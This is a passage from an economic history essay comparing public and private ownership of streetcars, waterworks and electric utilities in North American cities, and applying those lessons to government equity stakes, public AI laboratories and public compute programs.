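| Toronto, 1921 | $11.5 million | 7 cents, or four rides for 25 cents | 35 new routes by 1953; streetcars still run |
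| Detroit, 1922 | $19.85 million, after $15 million in bonds for rival lines | 5 cents, plus 1 cent for a transfer | Inherited the rival lines; paid the company in installments from fares |

### What the automobile explains

Seattle's streetcars lost a third of their riders in the 1920s. By 1930 the city had 90,000 private cars, which also slowed the streetcars by crowding the streets. Private ownership would not have stopped the decline. Seattle's last private line had defaulted on its bonds by the early 1930s and closed at the start of 1937. Fullerton had predicted in 1922 that competition from cars would keep growing whoever owned the tracks. Detroit's purchase went much better than Seattle's, but the city's fleet still shrank from 1,776 streetcars to 1,108 during the 1930s as buses took over some lines, according to Detroit Transit History.

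The purchase price mattered too. At Erickson's price, Seattle would have saved $8.7 million by 1929, more than twice the 1936 deficit and more than the $5.7 million that the whole replacement system cost in 1940. With that money, the city could have repaired its track or switched to buses years earlier. Seattle would probably still have lost its streetcars, but riders would have had better service in the meantime.

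Public ownership itself explains less. It let the city raise fares, and it may have kept lines open for people who could not afford cars. It also slowed hard decisions. The system's first annual report included a complaint about interference from the city council. In 1932 the council brought in Walter Brown, a private streetcar owner, as manager. He cut costs by eliminating every other stop on some lines. Riders hated the change and voted out the mayor. Brown left, but the next mayor kept most of his reforms.

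Toronto's streetcar system was also publicly owned, and the city kept it. The TTC, the city's transit agency, attributes its loss of riders in the 1930s mostly to the Depression and less to the automobile. Toronto had rebuilt its system before the Depression began, while Seattle had spent those years paying off the debt on its old one.

### Waterworks and public payrolls

The best evidence for public ownership comes from water companies. A federal survey in 1899 covered nearly a third of the country's water companies and found that public ones charged 24 percent less on average. The gap was wide among small companies, but large public companies charged little or no less than large private ones. Lower rates do not prove lower costs, since a city can cover a loss on water with taxes.

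Health is a better test of public ownership than a city's accounts, because an epidemic is harder to hide than a financial loss. The private company in New Orleans delivered muddy, unfiltered water from the Mississippi, downstream from thousands of towns that dumped sewage into the river. Most residents drank rainwater or bought bottled water instead. The city bought the waterworks in 1908 and immediately installed filters. Between 1905 and 1915, the length of water mains per resident grew by a factor of 4.5. Typhoid had been rising for years but began a lasting decline after the purchase.

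New Orleans was an extreme case, and American private companies were more likely than public ones to have filtration plants. But Beach, Troesken and Tynan found a similar effect across England and Wales in *Who Should Own and Control Urban Water Systems?*. They compared deaths in more than 600 districts from 1869 to 1910, using unpredictable delays in the takeover process. Public takeover cut typhoid deaths by nearly 20 percent but had no effect on deaths from diseases that water does not carry. If the towns that bought their waterworks had just been getting richer or cleaner, deaths from those diseases should have fallen too.

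The usual argument against public ownership was patronage. Using records of nearly 90,000 workers from around 1900, Troesken found that state and local employees in cities where patronage was common earned 40 percent more per hour than similar private workers and worked about a sixth fewer hours. At the city gasworks in Wheeling, West Virginia, the superintendent reportedly employed 20 percent more men than he needed because they were useful at elections. A utility that paid 40 percent more per hour and employed 20 percent more workers than it needed would spend 68 percent more on wages for the same work.

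The Wheeling report came from the National Civic Federation, whose leaders had raised money to fight municipal ownership and so had reason to look for examples like this one. Troesken instead describes the Federation as a lobby for municipal ownership, which would make its criticism of a city plant unusually credible. Troesken's wage figures do not depend on the Federation.

The worst damage from patronage appeared slowly. Water mains last 50 to 100 years, so a mayor could spend the maintenance budget on jobs or low rates and leave office before the pipes failed. By the late 1970s many city water systems in the United States could not meet federal quality guidelines, and cities began selling them to private companies, hoping for new investment. In Argentina, where overstaffed public companies could not afford to fix burst mains, infant mortality fell by as much as 25 percent after privatization.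 Deaths had also fallen in England after public takeovers, so in both countries the new owner may have helped mainly by spending money that the old one had not.

### Equity stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 President Trump talked about the federal government taking equity stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI has reportedly considered a 5 percent public stake. Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed a form of public ownership, and some critics of the industry want to nationalize it. A small stake would give the public income, while nationalization would also give it control.

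The income from a small stake is modest. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion in taxable profit. At the federal rate of 21 percent, it pays $2.1 billion in tax, leaving $7.9 billion for shareholders. A 5 percent stake entitles the government to $395 million of that, about as much as it would gain by raising the company's tax rate to 25 percent. One advantage of the stake over the tax is that its value can rise before the company makes any profit. But the government receives no cash from the stake unless the company pays dividends or the government sells its shares.

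Five percent of the votes would not let the government stop a training run or delay a release. Two deals from 2025 show that a government's control over a company need not depend on the size of its financial stake. The government took almost 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on its board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. In U.S. Steel, it received a "golden share" that pays no dividends but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. If the aim is safety, something like the golden share would do more than a much larger block of ordinary stock. The government could also get the same powers by passing a law, without owning anything.

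A stake would also give the government a reason to regulate the company less strictly. If a safety rule cut a developer's value by $100 billion, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion. Owning part of OpenAI but not Anthropic would give officials a reason to favor OpenAI when they award contracts. Equal stakes in every developer would remove that bias, but the government would then profit whenever the whole industry raised its prices.

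### Buying an AI laboratory

A government that bought an entire laboratory could inspect everything inside it and decide what it built. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes that kind of control. Even for supporters, Seattle's experience raises the problem of taking on long-term debt to buy something that soon goes out of date.

Suppose a government bought $100 billion of AI chips on the terms Seattle accepted in 1919, with 5 percent interest and no principal due until the third year. The first year would cost $5 billion. After four years, when the chips were no longer much use for training frontier models, the government would have repaid $11 billion of the principal and would still owe $89 billion on equipment it had to replace. If it instead repaid the principal in four equal annual installments, the first year would cost $30 billion, which is closer to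 the real expense of owning the chips.

A government that bought one of most AI laboratories would mostly be paying for its models, its staff and investors' hopes of future profit, rather than for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their chips. The models would fall behind within a year or so without further training. The staff could quit, and leading AI researchers are much harder to replace than streetcar conductors were in 1919. The government would have to pay for the investors' hopes, because the Constitution requires just compensation when it takes property, and courts normally measure that by market value. Cleveland's purchase formula of 1910 paid nothing for the franchise, but the company had agreed to that in advance.

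Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest avoiding the price problem by buying laboratories that fail. A bankrupt company is less able to hold out for a high price, as Puget's settlement at 36 cents on the dollar showed. But Seattle paid too much for Puget's streetcars in 1918, when they were also in trouble, because the city thought it could not do without the service. A government that regarded a failing laboratory as vital to national security would be in the same position. If lenders expected a rescue, they would also lend more freely to weak laboratories, which would increase the eventual cost of rescuing them.

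The opposite danger is that the government forces the price down, as cities could with water companies. The federal government suspended access to Anthropic's newest models, and it could do the same to a laboratory it wanted to buy. The owners would have one protection that water companies lacked, because cloud companies and private investors might also bid. That protection would be weak if antitrust or security rules excluded the richest bidders.

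Patronage would probably take a different form in a public laboratory. Leading AI researchers already earn far more than federal employees, so the government would be more likely to struggle to pay them enough than to overpay them. Politicians would have more to gain by steering data centers to their own districts or giving favored groups early access to new models. They could not neglect the laboratory for decades, as some mayors neglected water mains, because one year of underfunded computing could leave its models behind those of private rivals.

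## Public competitors to private suppliers

Buying a private utility meant agreeing on a price with the only seller. A city could avoid this negotiation by building its own plant and competing with the private company. Detroit did this with streetcars for little more than a year before it bought the company. A few cities competed with private electric companies for decades.

Customers could switch to the city's plant, so the private company had to match its price or lose them. Regulators and voters could also use the plant's accounts to estimate the real cost of electricity. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Yardsticking It to the Man, Then and Now* explains that this is why President Franklin Roosevelt and his allies called public utilities a "yardstick." The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, also points to the threat of a public takeover of private companies, which Roosevelt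 called the "birch rod in the cupboard."

### When a private company will match the price

A small public plant may not change a private company's price, however cheaply it sells. Suppose a company sells 50 million kilowatt-hours a year at 6 cents, with running costs of 1 cent, and the city opens a plant that sells at 4 cents. Matching that price would cost the company 2 cents on everything it sells, or $1 million a year. Keeping its old price would cost it 5 cents on each kilowatt-hour that the city takes away. If the city can supply only 5 million, the company loses $250,000 and does better to let those customers go. Matching pays only if the city could take more than 20 million, or 40 percent of the market. In general, the company should match when

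s > (p − m) / (p − c)

where s is the share of the market the public plant could take, p is the company's old price, m is the public price and c is the company's running cost.

The formula assumes that the company charges everyone the same price. If the company can cut prices only on the streets where the city has wires, even a small city plant will prompt a cut there, but customers elsewhere gain nothing. The formula also leaves out growth. A company that expects the city's plant to expand may cut its price early, hoping that voters will see less reason to pay for the expansion.

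Competition also means paying for two sets of wires. If each system in this example has fixed costs of $750,000 a year, one system can supply the city for 2.5 cents a kilowatt-hour and two can supply it for 4 cents. Customers who had been paying 6 cents are better off with two, even though their electricity costs more to deliver. They would be better off still with a public monopoly charging 2.5 cents, if it stayed as efficient without a rival.

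### Seattle City Light

Seattle's voters approved bonds for a hydroelectric plant on the Cedar River in 1902. The bonds totaled $500,000 according to HistoryLink and $590,000 according to the City of Seattle's *Electric Power*. The plant began lighting the streets in 1905, and the private company cut its price that year from 20 to 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, according to Snohomish County PUD's *Public power in Snohomish County*. Seattle City Light's *Four pivotal periods in City Light's century-plus history of public power* (2021) also credits the new plant with forcing private rates down. Both accounts come from public utilities, which have a reason to credit public competition for lower rates.

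Still, gradual improvements in generators can't explain a 40 percent cut in a year. Neither can the new plant's size, since City Light had only 500 customers in 1905, according to *Light and Power*, a 1924 newspaper article. The private company probably feared that the plant would grow. Voters approved more bonds to expand the plant in 1906, 1908 and 1910, according to HistoryLink, and lawsuits by private utilities delayed the first of those expansions. City Light had 15,000 customers by 1910 and 76,000 by 1924.

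By then City Light's highest rate was 5.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, and households paid 2 cents for each kilowatt-hour after the first 40 a month. Competition caused only part of this second drop, because electricity was getting cheaper across the country.

James D. Ross, who ran City Light for most of the years from 1911 to 1939, came to think that competition wasted money. Ross (1935) reported in *How Long Is the Yardstick?* that City Light served about 80 percent of Seattle's people but supplied only 56 percent of its electricity, which suggests that the private company had kept many of the large users. He estimated that the two systems had spent $30 million on duplicate equipment, at a continuing cost of $2.5 million a year, or about $7 for each resident. He thought City Light could have halved its rates without a competitor. Ross was trying to buy the competitor at the time, so he had reason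 to choose a high figure, but the direction of his argument agrees with the arithmetic above. Voters approved the purchase by 754 votes in November 1950, and the city completed it in 1951.

Ross cited nearby Tacoma as proof of what a public monopoly could do. According to a history by Snohomish County PUD, Tacoma bought its private company in 1893 and cut rates by 25 percent, then by another 25 percent the next year and by 75 percent in 1903. Together the cuts come to 86 percent. But much of the saving came from ending unusually high rates. Tacoma's rates before the purchase were nine times Seattle's, according to the same history, so even after all three cuts Tacoma would have paid about a quarter more than Seattle had in 1893.

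### Cleveland, Winnipeg and Toronto

Cleveland's city plant opened in July 1914 and charged about 3 cents a kilowatt-hour until 1957, according to Cleveland Historical's *Cleveland Municipal Light*. Ten years after it opened, the private Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company was still charging households 10 cents plus a monthly fee, according to *Cheap Electric Current*, a 1924 newspaper report. The company offered 5 cents only as its franchise neared expiration. *Light and Power* lists Cleveland among the cities where competition or public ownership had cut prices, in its case from 12.5 cents to 3, but only customers within reach of the city's wires could get the 3-cent rate.

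The company's choice makes sense under the formula. With a company price of 10 cents, a city price of 3 cents and running costs of perhaps 1 cent, matching the city's price would have paid only if the city could otherwise take 78 percent of the market. The city never came close to that share, which the Ohio appeals judge Jackson put at about 20 percent in a 1976 court opinion.

Regulators did not always accept a public plant's price as a yardstick. The Ohio Supreme Court (1919) decided a case in which the state's utility commission had rejected a city ordinance limiting a private company to 3 cents and found 10 cents reasonable. Cleveland's rival plants were charging the same two prices. A commission could argue that a public plant with few customers and no shareholders was a poor guide to a private company's costs.

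Cleveland's plant survived but deteriorated. The city often neglected it, and the private company hired away some of the plant's directors, according to Cleveland Historical. By the 1970s the plant was deep in debt, though its customers still paid 20 percent less than the private company's, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. The plant also needed the private company's help, because a small system has to buy power from elsewhere and bring it in over someone else's lines. Cleveland sued the company under antitrust law in 1975 and lost before a jury, according to the federal appeals judge Wellford. The city later asked the federal nuclear regulator to enforce a condition in the company's reactor license that required the company to connect the systems and carry the city's power. The company had offered to buy the plant in 1977, but voters refused to sell in 1979.

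Winnipeg got a stronger response. Its city system opened in 1911 with its own dam and a household price of a little over 3 cents, and the private company, which had been charging around 10 cents, lowered its price to compete. Toronto did not need its own dam because Ontario had created the Hydro-Electric Power Commission in 1906 to bring electricity from Niagara Falls and sell it to towns at cost. Toronto built only the local wires and began competing with the Toronto Electric Light Company in 1911. Its system had access to large-scale power from the first day, which Cleveland's lacked. Competition in Toronto lasted about a decade, until public buyers took over the private company in the early 1920s.

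### Taxes, interest and waterfalls

A public plant can charge less than a private one because of lower taxes or subsidies, even if it is no better run. By Ross's figures, public and private utilities in Washington State paid about 10 percent of their revenue in taxes in 1934. A plant that paid no tax could have charged a tenth less than a private company with otherwise the same costs. The Washington Policy Center, a think tank critical of public power, later estimated private companies' disadvantage in the state at 38 percent and blamed public subsidies. One of these subsidies was public utilities' right to buy power first from the federal dams at Bonneville and Grand Coulee.

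Interest costs mattered too. If the city in the earlier example borrows $5 million for its system at 4 percent and the private company pays 7 percent, the city saves $150,000 a year, or 0.3 cents on each of 50 million kilowatt-hours. The city's lower rate may reflect the risk that taxpayers bear rather than skilled management.

A public plant also repaid its bonds out of rates, while a private company kept paying its investors indefinitely. Ross expected the cost of power at City Light's Gorge plant to fall from 0.44 cents a kilowatt-hour to 0.08 cents over 16 years as the debt was repaid. He concluded that public rates must always end up lower. But earlier customers had paid off the plant for later ones through higher rates, so a comparison made in 1951 would overstate City Light's advantage.

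Good hydropower sites only partly explain the public systems' low rates. At six public systems that Ross examined, including Winnipeg's, generation cost between 0.29 and 0.49 cents a kilowatt-hour. Some large steam plants matched or beat those costs, and Cleveland's coal-burning plant sold electricity at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour. Distribution made up most of a household's bill. Ross calculated that if Seattle's dams had produced electricity for nothing, household rates would have fallen by only about 12 percent.

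He made the same complaint about the federal yardstick. If the price of household electricity were a 36-inch yardstick, the cost of generation would take up about 5 inches, so a family in Ohio could learn very little about the other 31 from a dam built in Tennessee. Ontario's commission did not seem to publish even its generating cost separately. To serve as a yardstick, a public supplier must perform the whole service and publish its accounts.

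### Studies of public and private electric companies

Evidence from individual cities can be misleading, since the cities with the most excessive private rates were probably the most likely to build a public plant. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by using larger samples.

*Property Rights versus Public Spirit* (Hausman and Neufeld 1991) compares public and private electric plants using plant-level data that the U.S. Commissioner of Labor collected in 1897 and 1898, before states regulated electric rates. It measures each plant against the best performance that other plants achieved. A plant that burned 100 tons of coal and employed ten people would be 80 percent efficient if a mix of other plants could produce as much with 80 tons and eight people. The public plants were significantly more efficient than the private ones. Because the measure uses physical inputs instead of costs,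 differences in taxes and access to cheap loans don't distort it. But many public plants of the 1890s did little except light the streets, which gave them a predictable load every night and may have made them easier to run well.

Emmons (1993), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, concluded that adding competition in the 1930s had worked better than regulating utilities as natural monopolies. In a fuller statistical study, *Implications Of Ownership, Regulation, And Market Structure For Performance*, Emmons (1997) used data on utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people for 1930 and 1942, before and after Roosevelt's reforms. The model estimated supply and demand together because a low price leads customers to use more electricity, which spreads the cost of the wires and makes the low price easier to sustain. A simple comparison would mix up the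 two effects.

Large cities were unusual. In *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, Kitchens and Jaworski (2016) assembled prices from more than 15,000 markets, covering nearly all residential electricity use in the United States. At typical levels of consumption, the difference between public and private prices was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940. They think the threat of public ownership explains this, since a town could replace a private company that charged too much with a public utility. Public utilities also had a reason to keep prices down, because voters could remove the officials responsible for them.

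That reading supports the birch-rod argument, but the same numbers would appear if ownership didn't matter. One test would be to compare private prices in states where towns could easily take over a utility with those in states where the law made it nearly impossible. Utilities evidently took the threat of takeover seriously. In Washington State, they lobbied for laws restricting cities' power to take over private systems, but voters rejected the restrictions every time they reached the ballot.

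The studies by Emmons and by Kitchens and Jaworski conflict less than they seem to. Two companies rarely sold electricity on the same streets, so most of the 15,000 markets had a single supplier, public or private. Seattle and Cleveland were exceptions.

### Politics after the plant is built

Public utilities are supposed to be more exposed to politics than private ones, and Seattle offers a colorful example. Mayor Frank Edwards fired Ross in 1931, the day before a vote on City Light's power to build its own dams. Voters recalled Edwards that July, and his successor reinstated Ross. (Seattle City Light counts 200,000 signatures on the recall petition, which would be more than half the city's population, children included, and seems improbable.)

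Later data point the other way. *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?* (Boylan, 2018) examined 339 private and 691 city-owned electric utilities from 1990 to 2014. Prices were 0.7 percent lower at private companies in years when their state elected a governor, and 0.5 percent lower at city utilities in years when their city elected a mayor. Both effects are tiny, about $7 and $5 on a yearly bill of $1,000, and the gap between them was statistically significant only in states with more corruption. Boylan's explanation is that states regulate private utilities, and voters know less about state officials than about their own mayor.

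City utilities were less likely than private companies to cut rates when their costs fell. When the cost of fuel and other energy inputs fell by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the chance of a cut in household rates rose by 8 percentage points at private companies and 5 points at city utilities. For business customers, the figures were 40 and 19 points. Boylan acknowledges that small size or slow management might explain the difference as well as politics could.

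### Public compute and Apertus

Governments have started to build public alternatives to private AI suppliers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) groups the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the European Union's EuroHPC program with data cooperatives and other shared resources between the market and the state. The two programs fit that category only loosely, since government agencies rather than users decide who gets computing time. Their size and whether they sell to anyone matter more for prices than how they are classified.

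| Project | Capacity | Money |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | About 3.8 exaflops when the pilot began in 2024, or a few thousand H100 chips | A federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years; the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million in 2025 for an operations center |
| CalCompute, California | None when a 2025 law set up a group to plan it, with a report due by January 2027 | None in that law |
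| AI factories, European Union | 19 sites chosen by late 2025; the largest computer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including supercomputers |
| Apertus, Switzerland | An open model trained on 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in the Alps supercomputer | About 6 million chip-hours, worth $12 million at $2 an hour |

Private data centers are much bigger. xAI's Colossus in Memphis had about 200,000 Nvidia chips by the middle of 2025, more than eight times as many as JUPITER, and companies have opened larger ones since. By Epoch AI's estimate, JUPITER would have added only about 1.4 percent to the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

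Money for public models is equally scarce. Latitude Media's *The case for AI as a public utility*, a sponsored article by an investor at a utility's venture fund, cites more than $850 million of investment in public AI laboratories, mostly nonprofits. That equals about a week of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

Some governments are planning on a larger scale. The European Union wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In October 2025, the US Energy Department announced plans to build a computer of similar size with Nvidia and Oracle for scientific research. Any of these facilities would be large enough to train a serious model, but Amazon and Microsoft customers couldn't switch to a computer reserved for government scientists.

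### Could a small public supplier lower the price of compute?

Suppose cloud companies rent out a chip for $3 an hour and it costs them 50 cents an hour to run. If a public supplier could take 1 percent of the market, then by the formula the largest price cut worth making would be 1 percent of the $2.50 margin, or 2.5 cents an hour. At their present size, public projects cannot force a noticeable cut. Most don't try to, because they give computing time to researchers and small companies that apply for it.

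To cut the price by 30 cents, a public supplier would have to be able to take 12 percent of the market. If the rental market consists of 5 million H100-equivalents, that is 600,000 chips. At $30,000 each, including the building, they would cost $18 billion. Replacing them every five years would cost $3.6 billion a year before electricity, around eight times the annual spending that the NAIRR task force proposed. A national government could afford this, but it would be very different from a research program.

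Seattle's private electricity company cut its price when City Light was tiny, because the city could plausibly build more. A government would find it harder to make that threat with compute. Seattle's dam added electricity that nobody else was going to produce, whereas a government that wants more chips has to compete with private buyers for TSMC's output. While chips are scarce, a public purchase mostly moves capacity from one user to another. The high price of compute may also come from the shortage rather than from market power, in which case a public supplier charging less would soon have a waiting list.

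NAIRR also depends on donations from private suppliers. Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology to the pilot, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. These gifts make the program more useful to researchers, but Cleveland's trouble with its rival's power lines shows the risk of relying on a competitor for an essential input.

Even a small public computer could serve as a yardstick for private prices. JUPITER's budget is about €500 million for the machine and six years of operation. If its 24,000 chips are busy 80 percent of the time, each chip-hour costs roughly half a euro, well below the $2 or more that cloud companies typically charged for similar chips in 2025. Some of the gap reflects a private owner's need to pay taxes and a return to investors, allow for idle hours, and plan for chips that may lose most of their commercial value before six years are up. A regulator could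 assess each of these items and ask a cloud company to account for the rest. Public computer centers would have to publish their costs in a comparable form, which would be far cheaper than building 600,000 chips' worth of capacity.

Such a yardstick would need frequent revision. If computation kept getting about 38 percent cheaper a year, a public supplier that set its price at cost and left it unchanged for two years would end up charging 2.6 times the cost of computation on new equipment. Boylan found that city utilities were slow to adjust, and that slowness is a bigger problem here than it was for electricity. Ross's complaint applies too, since the price of a chip-hour leaves out the cost of the researchers and data that go into a model.

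Capacity does not limit public models in the same way, because anyone can download Apertus and run it on rented chips. Its market share does not depend on how many computers Switzerland owns. A public model nearly as good as the leading private ones could hold down their prices everywhere at once, but Apertus is not that good. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and was well behind the frontier at its release in September 2025. Chinese companies already give away much stronger models, so any pressure that free models put on OpenAI's prices comes mainly from those models, and Apertus adds little.

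Apertus is more useful to people those companies have little reason to serve. Its developers published the training data and methods along with the model, so outside researchers can study how it learned what it did. About 40 percent of the training data was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. NAIRR serves a similar group by giving computing time to researchers, many of whom could not pay commercial rates for a large experiment.

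Public power was especially useful to rural customers. In the 1920s, a Washington farmer who wanted electricity from a private utility had to buy the poles, put them up, string the wire and give it all to the company. The company added the farmer's line to its rate base and charged the farmer a return on it, according to Snohomish County PUD. Voters responded in 1930 by allowing rural areas to form their own public utilities.

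## Leaving the company alone

Montreal never built a public plant to compete with its private electric company, and nobody effectively regulated the company's household rates between 1901 and 1944. The company's rights were perpetual, and the city could not afford to buy it. This is an example of acquiescence, in which a government grants long or perpetual rights, oversees the company weakly, and makes no credible threat to buy it or bring in a competitor. Acquiescence differs from a free market because the company still needs rights to streets and rivers that only a government can grant.

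### Why Quebec chose it

Quebec had many waterfalls, and its governments wanted factories. In *Discours de l'honorable Wilfrid Hamel sur le Bill 17*, the provincial minister Wilfrid Hamel (1944) recalled that French Canadians had been leaving for factory jobs in the United States, and that earlier governments had promoted industry to keep them at home. In *Regulatory Failure and Renewal*, Baldwin (1989) finds that the province sold water rights before 1907, often very cheaply, and afterward leased them at low rents, because it cared more about growth than revenue. Louis-Alexandre Taschereau, the premier from 1920 to 1936, thought growth depended on attracting private capital.

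Rates were also dropping without any order from a regulator. Montreal's household rate fell from 12.75 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1908 to 7.5 cents in 1911, so a politician could reasonably expect the problem to solve itself.

The companies used money to encourage this patience. During the bidding for Montreal's street-lighting contract of 1886, the board of the Royal Electric Company voted to award $17,000 in stock as commissions. In 1888 the city's chief electrician reported that a city plant would bring little advantage, and Royal Electric hired him soon afterward. Two aldermen on the council's lighting committee became prominent shareholders. In 1901 the Royal group kept the city's contract even though a rival had bid less. Baldwin attributes this to political influence and corruption. An auction like the one Demsetz proposed cannot lower prices if the council ignores the lowest bid.

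Baldwin also thinks language mattered. English speakers dominated Montreal's business community, and many of them did not want to hand an important industry to a city government that French-speaking voters controlled. These opponents had a respectable argument in the city's finances, which were so poor that the province put Montreal under an appointed commission from 1918 to 1921.

### Montreal Light, Heat and Power

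The Montreal Light, Heat and Power Company began in 1901 as a merger of the city's gas company and its main electric companies. Its charter permanently gave it those companies' franchise rights and let it use the streets of any municipality within 100 miles without asking permission. Its rights were not exclusive, but its longtime president, Herbert Holt, dealt with competitors by buying them, according to Hydro-Québec's *Empire Builder*. In 1903 it bought the Lachine company, which had a contract for power from a large new dam at Shawinigan. It later made peace with the dam's owner, and by 1910 each company had directors on the other's board.

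Montreal Light did not own the streetcars. The streetcar company had its own small electricity business, which served almost 14,000 customers by the end of the First World War, and sold it to Montreal Light in the 1920s. New Jersey's Public Service Corporation, which began in 1903, came closer to a full utility trust because it owned streetcars, gas and electricity across much of the state. Its first president, Thomas McCarter, resigned as state attorney general to run it. New Jersey left the company alone only until 1911, when the legislature gave a state commission power over rates.

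Quebec created a commission too, in 1909, but it could set rates only where a utility had no contract with the municipality. Montreal Light challenged its right even to investigate complaints about rates, and the commission never carried out a full rate review. Around the same time, Montreal asked the province for permission to build its own electric plant, which would have given the company modest competition. The province agreed on condition that the city also buy Montreal Light's plant, which served the suburbs as well and which the city could not afford.

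The province did act when a company needed higher prices. Montreal's streetcar company had fixed fares, and wartime inflation cut deeply into its earnings. In 1918 a provincial commission recommended a service-at-cost contract with a 6 percent return. Riders paid more, and the city, the company and a fund for reducing fares each got part of any surplus. Household electricity customers got no comparable protection from high rates.

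### Household rates in Montreal and Ontario

Neighboring Ontario had public power, so it is the obvious comparison. Baldwin gives these household rates, in cents per kilowatt-hour, for Montreal Light and for the Ontario towns that bought electricity from the provincial system.

| Year | Montreal | Ontario towns | Extra cost in Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 6.00 | 5.08 | 18 percent |
| 1917 | 5.00 | 3.20 | 56 percent |
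| 1920 | 4.80 | 2.56 | 88 percent |
| 1925 | 3.50 | 1.85 | 89 percent |
| 1930 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 86 percent |

The 1930 figure for Montreal is the highest rate on a sliding scale, so heavier users paid less on average. Even so, Montreal's rate fell by half between 1914 and 1930, while Ontario's fell by more than two thirds.

In 1933 large industrial customers paid 0.57 cents in Quebec and 0.68 in Ontario, while households paid 3.25 cents in Quebec and 1.77 in Ontario. Only large users paid less in Quebec, but they bought about two thirds of the province's electricity, so its average price for all customers was still lower than Ontario's.

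Farmers did worst. *La question de l'électricité au Québec durant les années trente* (Faucher 1992) describes a 1934 survey of 143 places in Quebec, 39 percent of which had no electricity. No more than a tenth of farms were connected. The farmers who sent in their bills used 29 kilowatt-hours a month and paid an average of 9.79 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### What explains the difference

In *Electricity in Quebec before Nationalization*, Geloso (2022) argues that the comparison with Ontario is unfair. Taxes on Quebec's private companies grew from 16.5 percent of their expenses in 1925 to 32.8 percent in 1939, while Ontario did not tax its own system and partly supported it with tax money. After adjusting for what Ontarians paid as taxpayers, Geloso finds that prices were lower in Quebec. The paper comes from the Montreal Economic Institute, a think tank sympathetic to privatization, but Hamel,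 who was arguing for a public takeover, also complained that federal taxes put Quebec's private companies at a disadvantage.

The companies' taxes can explain at most about half of the difference. In 1934 the average household rate was 3.43 cents in Quebec and 1.77 cents in Ontario. If taxes made up a quarter of a Quebec household's bill, removing them would have cut the rate to about 2.6 cents, still 45 percent above Ontario's.

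Ontario's industrial customers can't have paid for most of what the province's households saved on electricity. In 1933, the industrial rate was 0.11 cents higher in Ontario than in Quebec, which cost Ontario's industrial customers about $3.2 million. Ontario households paid $13.6 million less than they would have at Quebec's rate. Even if all the extra money from industry went to households, it covered less than a quarter of that saving.

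Much of the remaining gap may come from how much electricity people used. Faucher reports average household use of 1,558 kilowatt-hours a year in Ontario and 621 in Quebec. (Faucher calls these figures per person, but total sales were far too small for that, so they must be per customer.) If maintaining a home's connection and sending the bills cost $12 a year, that would be 1.9 cents a kilowatt-hour for the Quebec household and 0.8 cents for the Ontario one. Low rates encourage people to buy electric stoves, and the added use spreads the fixed cost over more kilowatt-hours, which helps the utility keep rates low. Montreal Light had no competitor to force it to try a rate cut, though Quebec's households were poorer and might not have responded as strongly to one.

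Geloso also finds that Montreal had the fifth-lowest household rates among 62 North American cities in 1923–1925. Most of the American cities had state commissions by then, so Montreal's households paid lower rates with almost no regulation than many American households did with it. Cheap hydropower must explain some of this, but the ranking makes it hard to argue that leaving the company alone produced unusually high prices, though it is easier to show that Montreal's households could have paid less.

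### Profits and the value of a monopoly

Montreal Light's profits are hard to judge because the company consistently refused to open its books, according to Hydro-Québec's *1930-1944*. Critics said the company had issued far more stock than its property justified and charged customers enough to pay dividends on it. T.-D. Bouchard, a mayor who became one of the industry's leading opponents, pointed out that in 1934 generating capacity represented $144 of capital per horsepower in Quebec and $127 in Ontario, although Quebec had better sites. He blamed fictitious capital, bribes and fees to politically connected lawyers. He may have been right, but a 13 percent difference in capital cannot explain household rates nearly twice as high.

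The valuation rules mattered more than Bouchard's figures suggest. A 1937 Quebec law let electric companies count their franchises and goodwill as part of their physical assets. Like the American courts' "fair value" rule, this was circular, because a monopoly that charged more had a more valuable franchise, which then justified the higher rates. Quebec repealed the provision in 1940.

### The case for restraint

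One argument for leaving the company alone is that Montreal's household rate fell 76 percent between 1908 and 1930. Private companies also built the dams that drew paper and aluminum mills to Quebec, and they sold power to large industrial users more cheaply than Ontario did. A regulator who forced household rates down in 1905 might have discouraged companies from building some of those dams.

Early rules can also lock an industry into the wrong structure. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let local governments buy an electric company after 21 years at a price that excluded goodwill. Investors had little reason to build a system they might lose so soon, and in 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years. Baldwin notes that British companies also struggled to build plants of an efficient size because they could not easily cross local boundaries. Montreal Light's 100-mile charter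 avoided that problem. Lawmakers in 1882 could not have known that alternating current would soon make large regional systems cheaper than small local ones. Goldstein and Salib make the related argument that some temporary market power encourages innovation in AI.

This is a good argument for leaving a young industry's technology alone, but a weaker one for leaving its prices alone indefinitely. Ontario's rates fell faster than Montreal's after 1914, so cheaper technology did not depend on leaving the company alone.

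In 1910 the town of Saint-Hyacinthe set out to generate its own electricity for public services, and the private company cut its rate from about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour to 7.5. The town closed its plant in 1916. In 1933, after seventeen years without a competitor and great advances in generation, the company was charging households 7.5 cents. The town then built a diesel plant and charged households 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 60 and 1.5 cents after that. According to Faucher, the company responded by removing the meters and offering a flat rate as low as 75 cents a month.

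### From warning to expropriation

The Depression turned household rates into a political cause. In Quebec City, a dentist named Philippe Hamel campaigned against a private company that charged 5.5 cents in 1929. The city asked the legislature three times for authority to take over the service, without success. In November 1933 its council gave up and renewed the company's contract nearly two years early. To explain this, Baldwin stresses that the city had run out of money, while Faucher points to the mayor's unexplained dealings with the company.

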